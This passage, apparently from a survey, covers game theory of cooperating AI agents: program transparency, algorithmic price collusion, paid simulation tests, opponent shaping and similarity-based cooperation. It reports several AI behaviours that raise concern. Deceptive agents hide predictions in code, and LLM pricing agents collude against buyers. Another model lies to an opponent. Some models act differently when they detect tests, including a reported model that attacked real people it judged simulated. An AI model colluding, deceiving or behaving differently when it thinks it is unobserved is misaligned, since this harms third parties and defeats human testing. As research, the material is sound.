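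Each agent had one of three instructions. Payoff-maximising agents only had to maximise their score. Cooperative agents had to maximise their score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent wherever it helped, including through how their code looked.

Agents of every type earned the most against cooperative opponents. Payoff-maximising and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately, and deceptive agents didn't score much higher than their opponents. Payoff-maximising agents did best in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by pairing.

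GPT-4o classified how each new program responded to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied the opponent's logic. Deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses most often, and only they used feints with any frequency. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent always followed a simple greedy rule, so it planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and hide the prediction behind a decoy function. The finished program predicts the move but has no decoy, so the prediction is visible in its code.

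In the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat. They read the opponent's code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards, relying on the history of play instead. This looks more like ordinary reciprocity than the program equilibria of the previous section. Tit for tat isn't quite stable, because the agents knew that a match lasted ten rounds. Against tit for tat, a program that cooperates nine times and then defects earns 32, while one that always cooperates earns 30. Reading the code could remove this advantage, since a program could check whether its opponent's code defects in the last round. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner claim only approximate equilibria.

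Another experiment aimed to make copy-matching less fragile. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents independently wrote programs, with instructions to make them cooperate if the opponent's code looked similar enough to their own. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. However, the prompt also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat, so it is unclear how much comparing code contributed to this rate.

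Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate replicator dynamics in a population of payoff-maximising, cooperative and deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents took over whatever the starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is a simpler game, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

### A belief instead of the code

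These agents could read their opponent's whole program. Real agents will often know less, perhaps only that a partner runs on a model from the same company, or how it answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a *belief* about its opponent, a probability for each program the opponent might be using. A *transparency map* determines which belief a program forms when it faces each possible opponent.

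At one extreme, every opponent produces the same belief. A program then always receives the same input and can't respond to its opponent, so choosing a program is the same as choosing an action in the ordinary game, and both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At the other extreme, the belief puts all the probability on the opponent's actual program. This is equivalent to reading the code, so the cooperative program equilibria are possible again.

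Under partial transparency, a program needs a rule for acting when it is unsure which opponent it faces. Duclaux and colleagues give each program a caution level α. The program cooperates if it believes there is at least an α probability that its opponent is one it would cooperate with if it could read the code. Take DupocBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Suppose it believes there is a 70% chance that it faces a copy of itself and a 30% chance that it faces a program that always defects. It cooperates if α is 0.6 and defects if α is 0.8. At 0.6, it may cooperate with a defector and earn 0, which never happens to DupocBot when it can read its opponent's code.

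The transparency level *t* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes:

*t* = 1 − (remaining uncertainty) / log₂ *N*

Here *N* is the number of possible programs, and the remaining uncertainty is an average in bits. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty starts at 3 bits. If a signal always narrows them down to two equally likely programs, 1 bit remains, so *t* is 2/3.

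The experiments used the same eight programs as the full-transparency simulations in the previous section. Each belief gave more weight to programs that resembled the actual opponent, either in behaviour or in code structure. Duclaux and colleagues raised *t* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and recorded when an equilibrium with full cooperation first appeared.

| Caution level α | Threshold for *t*, behavioural signals | Threshold for *t*, code signals |
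|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs need more transparency. Under replicator dynamics, every simulated population reached full cooperation when transparency was at or above these same thresholds, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time.

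The thresholds above assume that DupocBot fails to find the proofs it needs against two of the other programs. Whether it can find them depends on the unsolved problem in logic from the previous section. If it does find them, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but among more cautious programs, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency and disappear before the high ones.

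The thresholds also depend on programs taking their beliefs as given. In these experiments, a program always assigns the highest probability to its actual opponent, so a program that acted on the most likely candidate would identify its opponent correctly at any transparency above zero. The experiments show how much information this cautious rule needs, and a cleverer agent may need far less.

### Cooperation at a third party's expense

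Duclaux and colleagues see the rise in cooperation as a warning. People sometimes rely on AI systems to check one another, and those checks fail if the systems cooperate to hide problems. The agents face the same dilemma as before, but the people relying on the checks want them to defect.

Price-fixing has this structure, with keeping prices high as cooperation among the sellers and undercutting as defection. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated a market with four sellers whose costs are 1 per unit. If each seller maximises its own profit, each charges 1.33 and earns 0.08. If they maximised their joint profit, each would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20. But a seller who then cut its price to 1.50 would earn 0.34 and reduce the others' profits to 0.08 each.

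The buyers are the third party, and 24% of them buy nothing at the high price, compared with 2% at the low price. Lee's demand formula implies that the buyers lose 0.66 in total and the four sellers together gain 0.48, so the sellers' cooperative equilibrium, if they can sustain one, does more harm than good.

Lee had small, cheap language models from four companies set prices for 200 rounds. The models couldn't communicate, and their prompt told them to maximise long-run profit without mentioning coordination. Markets with four Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available from joint pricing, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets captured none, but buyers didn't benefit, because prices drifted above even the joint-profit level. Mixed markets were on average no less collusive than single-model ones, although the market with one seller of each kind was less collusive.

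The information a model receives may also matter. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that models kept prices high against each other when they set a new price every round and saw the full history of rivals' prices. Models that saw only summaries of their own profits, and updated their pricing occasionally, moved towards competitive prices. These results fit the finding that transparency helps agents collude, but the two set-ups differed in several ways, so information may not fully explain the difference in prices.

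Collusive prices can arise without two sophisticated sellers. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes a result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, who treat deploying a pricing algorithm as a commitment. One seller commits to a standard type of algorithm that learns to do about as well as the best fixed price in hindsight. If a rival then roughly maximises its own profit against that algorithm, prices end up above the competitive level.

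Evidence from real markets supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. According to the working-paper version, margins in markets with two stations didn't change when only one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. The study had to infer which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in how they set prices.

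Many competing US landlords use the same pricing software. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found that a model in which users of the same software maximise joint profit fits rents from 2005 to 2019 better than one in which they compete. They estimate that this coordination added $25 a month to the rent of each of 4.2 million homes. In their slides on the study, they instead give $53, report no such coordination between users of different software, and caution that the results are not forensic evidence of price-fixing. The software also made rents more responsive to the market, so they fell further in downturns. Pooling landlords' data can change rents without collusion, and Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are trying to separate this effect from that of collusion.

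Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes, so it may not cover separate models that each arrive at high prices without being told to. Prosecutors have a stronger basis for a case when sellers share pricing software. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) describes the lawsuit that the US Justice Department and eight states brought that August against RealPage, the main supplier of rental pricing software. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, and a federal court had allowed a group of states to pursue their claims against RealPage and three landlords.

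## Predicting a partner by running it or by modelling how it learns

A person or firm deciding whether to trust an AI agent may be able to run a copy of it first and watch what it does. Running the copy costs money, and only one side predicts the other, unlike when programs run each other before acting. If the agent keeps learning, its partner also has to predict how it will change.

### Paying for a test before trusting an agent

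*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a saver, Alice, who has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But if Bobble has instructed it to defect, it pretends to malfunction and takes the whole $150,000. Alice expects this and declines the offer, so neither side earns anything.

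Bobble then shares enough of the assistant's code that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in a sandbox and find out what the assistant will do. If it cooperates, she trusts it, and if it defects, she walks out. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
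| **Simulate** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would skip the test to save $7,000. But if she always skipped it, Bobble would defect. In equilibrium, both therefore randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other with no reason to change.

Suppose Bobble defects with probability *d*. In thousands of dollars, Alice earns an average of 25 − 125*d* by trusting blindly and 18 − 25*d* by testing, which are equal when *d* is 7%. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice tests. By defecting, it earns 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she tests, so its two options have the same average payoff when she trusts blindly one time in six and tests otherwise. At these probabilities, Alice averages $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. Bobble steals the money only when it defects and Alice trusts blindly, which happens in about 1.2% of cases.

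A cheaper test makes Bobble defect less often but doesn't change how often Alice tests. A test saves her $100,000 whenever it catches a defection, so its average value is $100,000 times Bobble's defection rate, *d*. Alice will test some of the time, rather than always or never, only if this value equals the test's price. If a test costs $1,000, Bobble therefore defects 1% of the time. Alice still tests five times in six, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in general, except at a finite number of prices where the equilibrium changes abruptly.

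If the test costs more than $20,000, this equilibrium no longer exists, because Bobble would defect more than 20% of the time and Alice would do better to walk out. The old equilibrium still exists whatever the test costs. For example, if Alice expects the assistant to defect at least 72% of the time, a $7,000 test isn't worth buying, so she walks out without testing and Bobble gains nothing by becoming more honest.

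### When testing helps and when it does harm

Alice's only problem is trust. If Bobble could publicly bind its assistant to cooperate, both sides would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game. Kovařík and colleagues show that in every game with this property, leaving aside some with tied payoffs, adding a test that uses few enough resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides than any in the original game.

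Testing can also solve some coordination problems. In Stag Hunt, suppose one hunter always tests what the other will do, perhaps because someone pays for the test. The other hunter can then safely choose stag, because the first will see this and do the same, so the equilibrium in which both hunt hare disappears.

In other games, testing destroys cooperation. Suppose two people can start a business that would be worth 100 to each. One of them will keep the profit in an account with a four-letter password. The partner could guess the password and steal the money, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail, so the partner doesn't try and the business goes ahead. If the partner could easily simulate the account holder's choice of password, the theft would succeed. The account holder foresees this and refuses to start the business, which leaves both worse off.

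A test can even hurt the player who runs it, although it is free and nobody has to use it. Kovařík and colleagues give this game, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player earns more from Left whatever the row player does, so it chooses Left, and the row player chooses Down and gets 2. If the row player can see the column player's choice before moving, there is a second equilibrium. The column player can now commit to Right, because it knows that the row player will see this and reply with Up. In this equilibrium, the row player gets 1 and the column player gets 2.

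No simple rule separates the games where simulation helps from those where it does harm, and working this out for a large game can be computationally intractable. Kovařík and colleagues therefore advise determining the effect of simulation in each setting before introducing it.

### Agents that randomise

The calculations so far assume that a test reveals the exact action the agent will take. But an agent might randomise in a way the tester can't predict, so that a test reveals only the probability of each action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can remove the whole benefit of testing.

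Their trust game has slightly different numbers. Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. If it cooperates, each side gains $20,000, and if it defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. A test costs $2,000. Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still trust it after seeing the result. The same reasoning favors 98% over 99%, and so on down to 83.3%, where Alice breaks even on average if she lends. Buying a test would then always lose her money, so she doesn't buy one. The only equilibrium is again for her to walk out.

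Alice does better if she can also trust the robot partially, say by keeping her money in a safer but more heavily taxed place. This option earns each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses $25,000 and Bob gains that amount. Bob now has a reason not to lower the cooperation rate below about 88%, because Alice would then prefer partial trust and his expected gain would fall from about $29,000 to $12,000. At 88%, full trust earns Alice nearly $6,000 on average, which she can use to pay for a test.

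In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88% robot, but in 8% of cases he sends one that always defects. Alice tests in about 31% of cases and otherwise trusts partially without testing. She averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200.

Kovařík and colleagues find that such tests can also help when the players face problems of trust and coordination together. The tests never help if the agent sees the tester's move before choosing its own. Unpredictability has the advantage of protecting privacy. An account holder with a randomly generated password can safely let a business partner simulate them, because the simulation doesn't reveal the password.

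### Agents that may be inside the test

Two agents could also jointly watch a simulation of their interaction before they act. A single simulation doesn't help them in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because agents who have just watched one know they are in the real interaction, where nobody will respond to what they do, so they defect.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, make the simulation contain further simulations. In outline, the procedure is:

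```
play:
    with probability p:
        history = the result of running "play" again
    otherwise:
        history = empty
    show both agents the history
    let both agents choose an action
    return the history with these actions added
```

Only the outermost actions have real consequences, and the agents care only about those. But every agent sees the same kind of input, a list of earlier actions that may be empty, so none can tell whether it is real or simulated.

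Suppose both agents use grim trigger, cooperating unless the history contains a defection. An agent that sees only cooperation has a 1 − *p* chance of being real. If it is real, defecting earns it 4 instead of 3. If it is simulated, the agents one level up will see the defection and defect, and so will all the agents above them, leaving the real agents with 1 instead of 3. Defecting therefore gains 1 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 2 with probability *p*, so it is no better than cooperating if *p* is at least 1/3.

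This is the same threshold as for the discount factor δ in the repeated game, and Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two settings are equivalent for any game and any number of players. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. The folk theorem therefore applies here too, and the equilibria still include lopsided ones and one in which everyone defects. The problem of a known last round also arises if the number of simulations has a fixed limit, because an agent that sees the maximum number of simulations knows it is real.

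The arrangement would work today for simple programs. Kovarik and colleagues imagine two donors who each want to give more if the other does. Each submits a program to a trusted third party, which runs the nested simulations and pays out what the outermost programs choose. These programs receive only a list of numbers, so they cannot distinguish a simulation from the real run. An agent that donated through its owner's online bank account would receive much more information, and to simulate it the third party would have to build a convincing copy of the bank's systems.

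### Whether models can tell a test from real use

Suppose Alice's assistant can recognise the sandbox, so it passes every test but defects in a fraction *r* of real cases. She then earns 25 − 125*r* on average and loses money if *r* is above 20%, even when the test is free.

Language models are fairly good at recognising tests when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from evaluations and some from real use. Each model rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random record of real use between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best. The evaluations were mostly standard benchmarks, however, and a test based on a buyer's own task would probably be harder to recognise.

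Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, whereas agents trying to look trustworthy would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was right or wrong.

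Other evidence is less reassuring for Alice. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post based on a couple of days' work, the researcher peralice put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line only reduced the previous version's rate from 57% to 53% (Fable 5.1). According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested sometimes made it more likely to misbehave.

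A tester with access to the model's internals has some defence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then made it behave during a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activations. A buyer like Alice will rarely have this access to a company's model.

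Recursive joint simulation can work even if agents can partly tell simulation from reality, as long as they remain unsure which they are in. By the calculation above, an agent should cooperate as long as it thinks the chance that it is real is at most 2/3. If *p* is 99%, that chance starts at 1%. To raise it above 2/3, the agent would need a clue about 200 times as common in reality as in the simulations, and access to a live bank account could well be one.

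The agent must also care about what its simulated actions lead to, and some models seem to treat a suspected simulation as permission to behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the security test it was undergoing at the UK's AI Security Institute. In recreations of the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

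### Why independent learners drift towards defection

A test predicts what an agent will do now. If both agents keep learning from their results, each one's behaviour also affects how the other learns to act.

With the common payoffs, an agent that cooperates with probability *p* earns 1 − *p* + 3*q* on average if its partner cooperates with probability *q*. *Reinforcement learning* makes actions more likely if they have earned more reward, so it lowers *p*. The partner's learning lowers *q* in the same way. Each agent learns as if the other's behaviour were fixed, and both move towards always defecting, which earns them 1 each.

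Repeating the game isn't enough to stop this. Suppose the first agent copies its partner's last move with probability *r* and otherwise defects. If the partner cooperates with probability *q*, then over many rounds the first agent cooperates at a rate of *rq*, so it earns 1 − *rq* + 3*q* and the partner earns 1 − *q* + 3*rq*. If *r* is above 1/3, the partner earns more by cooperating and will learn to do so. But the first agent treats *q* as fixed, and on that assumption copying only lowers its payoff, by *rq*. It therefore learns to copy less, and once *r* falls below 1/3 the partner learns to defect.

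In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced *learning with opponent-learning awareness*, or LOLA, which corrects this mistake by anticipating the partner's next learning step. This began a line of research called *opponent shaping*. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' behaviour, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in proportion to ∂V₁/∂θ₁, the effect on its own payoff if the partner stays the same. LOLA adds a second term:

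change in θ₁ ∝ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Here η is the size of the partner's learning step. The last factor measures how changing θ₁ alters the direction of the partner's learning, and the factor before it measures how much the partner's change helps or hurts the first agent.

In the copying example, θ₁ is *r* and θ₂ is *q*, so the rule gives −*q* + 3η(3 − *r*). With *q* at 0.5, *r* at 0.4 and η at 0.1, an ordinary learner gets −0.5 and copies less, while LOLA gets +0.28 and copies more. In the one-shot game, the added term is zero because the partner gains by defecting whatever the first agent does, so LOLA learns to defect there too.

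### Teaching language models to reciprocate

LOLA learned tit for tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used Advantage Alignment, a successor that needs less computation, in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*.

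They first checked whether language models need such a method, since these models have already absorbed human habits of cooperation. They trained models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with ordinary reinforcement learning in three repeated games, and all of them learned to play greedily. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model cooperated to some extent at first but stopped during training.

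In Trust-and-Split, the richest of the three games, two players divide ten coins each round. Each has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, the other at 1. The players exchange messages and then state simultaneously how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. Players who tell the truth and leave all the coins to whoever values them more each average 50 per round. If both always ask for everything, they each average 27.5. With ordinary training, the models told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for everything.

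Advantage Alignment changes how strongly training reinforces each action. An agent's *advantage* in a round, A, is how much better its results were than expected. Ordinary training reinforces agent 1's action in round *t* in proportion to A₁(*t*). Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(*t*) + βγ · A₂(*t*) · [γA₁(*t* − 1) + γ²A₁(*t* − 2) + …]

where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the new term. If recent rounds have gone well for agent 1, the bracket is positive and training reinforces actions that help agent 2. If they have gone badly, the bracket is negative and training reinforces actions that hurt agent 2. The agent thus learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment.

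The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split for versions of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The greedy agents were trained in the ordinary way, on their own reward, and the cooperative agents were trained on the two players' total reward.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
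| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The cooperative agents do best with each other but lose heavily to greedy ones. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment give up some of the gains from cooperation in return for protection against greedy ones, and they somewhat exploit partners that cooperate unconditionally.

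Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to beat a fixed opponent. The agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning, learned to take more and more of the coins. One of its tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. Another agent, trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate. This is close to what an equilibrium requires, although training one kind of learner against an agent can't rule out a better strategy.

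The method isn't yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues tried a model from another family, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down into malformed text. Training also requires the partner's advantages, which competing companies might not want to share, though the finished agent doesn't need them. The experiments had only two players, but *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for larger groups that sums the new term over all the other agents.

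Knowing how a partner learns also helps an agent exploit it. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Segura and colleagues trained language model agents to influence a learning opponent only through their play. In Stag Hunt and a modified Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents guided their opponents to outcomes that were better for both. In the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they steered their opponents towards the outcomes that gave the shaping agent the highest payoff.

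## Agents that know how alike they are

Two agents may be able to cooperate without reading or running each other's programs if they know they make decisions in the same way. AI agents will often be in this position, because many users choose among the same few leading models. Suppose two users each send an agent into a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and both agents run the same model with the same instructions. Whatever one decides, the other will probably decide too.

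### Hofstadter's letter

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a letter asking twenty friends to each choose one move, cooperate or defect, to play against all nineteen others. He told them to maximise their own winnings and consult no one. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

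Hofstadter thought all the players should cooperate. Two children who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. Similarly, if reasoning alone settles what to do in the dilemma, then all rational players must reach the same answer, because they face the same problem. They will either all cooperate or all defect, and each player prefers that they all cooperate. He called players who reason like this, and count on each other to do so, *superrational*.

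Fourteen of the twenty defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15. One defector, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over the choice, but reasoned that his move couldn't affect anyone else's and that he might as well treat the others' moves as fixed. Some of the cooperators had reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want to go on record as a defector.

A defector can accept that all rational players will reach the same answer and still think the answer is to defect, because defecting is dominant. Defectors and cooperators disagree about whether a player may count the others' matching choices as a benefit of its own choice.

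### Evidential and causal reasoning

Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges an action by the results it should expect, given that it takes that action. Under *causal decision theory*, it counts only the results the action causes. The two theories usually lead to the same choice, but they lead to different choices when an agent faces a copy of itself.

Let *p* be the probability that the partner makes the same choice. With the common payoffs, an evidential reasoner compares

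- cooperating: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- defecting: 1*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*

and cooperates if *p* is above 2/3. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.3. Against an exact copy, the comparison is 3 against 1.

A causal reasoner objects that this calculation has the partner cooperating with probability *p* if the agent cooperates and 1 − *p* if it defects, even though the agent's choice has no effect on what the partner does. If the partner cooperates with a fixed probability *q*, cooperating earns 3*q* and defecting earns 3*q* + 1, so defecting is always better by 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision aims at a good outcome and not merely at evidence of one.

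The evidential reasoner can reply that two copies who follow the advice to defect get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. The causal reasoner answers that each copy still did the best it could, given what the other was going to do. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022) argues that the causal theorists are right about games played once, and that the opposing intuition is correct only for games that repeat indefinitely.

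### Choosing a policy instead of an action

Designers of AI agents can avoid this dispute. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), the players are the people who deploy the agents. Each submits a *policy*, and before acting, each policy receives a single number, perhaps from a trusted third party, that measures how different the two policies are. A player's choice of policy affects this number, which affects what the other player's policy does. Even a strictly causal reasoner can therefore have a good reason to submit a policy that cooperates with similar ones.

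Their main example uses the common payoffs. Each player submits a policy consisting of a threshold, and the policy cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0 and both policies always cooperate.

Now suppose one player lowers its threshold to 1 − *x*, where *x* is at most 1/2. The gap grows to *x*. This player's policy cooperates if *x* plus the noise is at most 1 − *x*, which has probability 1 − 2*x*. The partner's policy cooperates if *x* plus the noise is at most 1, which has probability 1 − *x*. The player who lowered its threshold earns, on average,

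1 − (1 − 2*x*) + 3(1 − *x*) = 3 − *x*.

With a threshold of 0.9, for example, the agent cooperates 80% of the time, its partner cooperates 90% of the time, and the agent earns 2.9 instead of 3. Lower thresholds reduce its payoff further. Raising the threshold above 1 also widens the gap, so the partner defects more often and the agent gains nothing. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

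Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, in which both players cooperate only part of the time. If both thresholds are 0 or below, both players always defect, which is also an equilibrium.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. If an outcome gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold it to, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium, and the measure needs only two values. It is 0 if both players submit the policies chosen to support the outcome and 1 if either submits anything else. Each chosen policy plays its part of the outcome when the measure is 0 and punishes the other player when it is 1. A single bit can therefore support every outcome that fully readable code can.

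This measure can support lopsided deals because it is tailored to the outcome and may rate two different policies as alike and two identical ones as different. A second theorem rules out such deals under more natural conditions. The measure must treat the players equally, rate copies as most alike, and allow a player to look as different as possible whatever it plans to do. Then, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar symmetric games, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. Otherwise, the player who gets less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. Similarity may therefore make it easier to settle on one equilibrium than readable code does.

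### Can neural networks learn this?

To test whether learning leads to such equilibria, Oesterheld and colleagues built a harder version of the dilemma. The players are two networks, and each action is a function that counts as more cooperative the closer it is to one target function and the further from another. Full mutual cooperation gives each player −1, and full mutual defection gives each −5. The measure of difference between the networks is the average distance between their outputs, plus noise. The networks took turns learning to respond as well as possible to each other.

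When the networks started from random settings, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection. A network gains nothing by cooperating with a partner whose behaviour doesn't depend on how similar the two are, so neither network has an incentive to start cooperating.

In 28 further runs, each network first trained to do well both against a copy of itself and against random networks. All of the networks learned to cooperate when differences were small and to move towards defection when they were larger. After the two networks in each pair had trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs were in partly cooperative equilibria. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

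These results show that learning can reach such equilibria, but only with help. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, then quickly lost some of that cooperation. The game also favoured cooperation more than the usual one does, since cooperating gave the partner five times what the cooperator gave up. Oesterheld and colleagues add that practice against random networks may not prepare a policy for a trained, uncooperative opponent.

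### Telling language models how similar they are

Language models can respond to information about similarity without special training. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models to maximise their own points in a one-shot game against an agent whose decision-making was X% similar to theirs. They defined similarity in the prompt as how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. They also told the models that the other agent was trying to maximise its own points and saw the same information. X ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and each model answered ten times at each level.

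The main game was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player scored 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 3. With no mention of similarity in the prompt, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

| Model | Cooperation as stated similarity rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From never to always, with a sharp switch |
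| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From never to always, over several levels |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at a stated similarity of between 60% and 80%. The right threshold depends on what the percentage means. If it is the probability that the partner makes the same choice, these payoffs favour cooperating only above 75%. But most models that did a calculation assumed that the partner would copy their choice with probability *s* and would otherwise do what it would have done anyway, usually defect. Cooperating then earns 2*s* on average and defecting earns 1, so the threshold is 50%. With the common payoffs, the threshold is 2/3 on the first reading and 1/3 on the second.

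Kundu and colleagues turn the second reading into an equilibrium concept. In this equilibrium, everyone plays the same strategy, and no player can gain by switching if it expects each of the others to make the same switch with probability *b*. At *b* = 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. At *b* = 1, it describes exact copies, who choose the shared strategy that is best for all of them.

The concept predicts some of the models' behaviour well. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of a partner's cooperation, so that mutual cooperation was worth 5 or 10, the predicted threshold fell to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once similarity reached 10% to 30%. In the original game, Gemini with high reasoning effort switched sharply to cooperating at around 50%. But when the prompt gave the percentage of difference instead of similarity, Gemma cooperated only at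 0% different, and Claude Haiku always defected.

### The models' reasons

Kundu and colleagues had another language model sort the explanations into 17 categories. The models' own payoff was an important consideration throughout, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of explanations. The models therefore seem to have cooperated because they expected it to increase their own payoff, not out of kindness towards similar agents.

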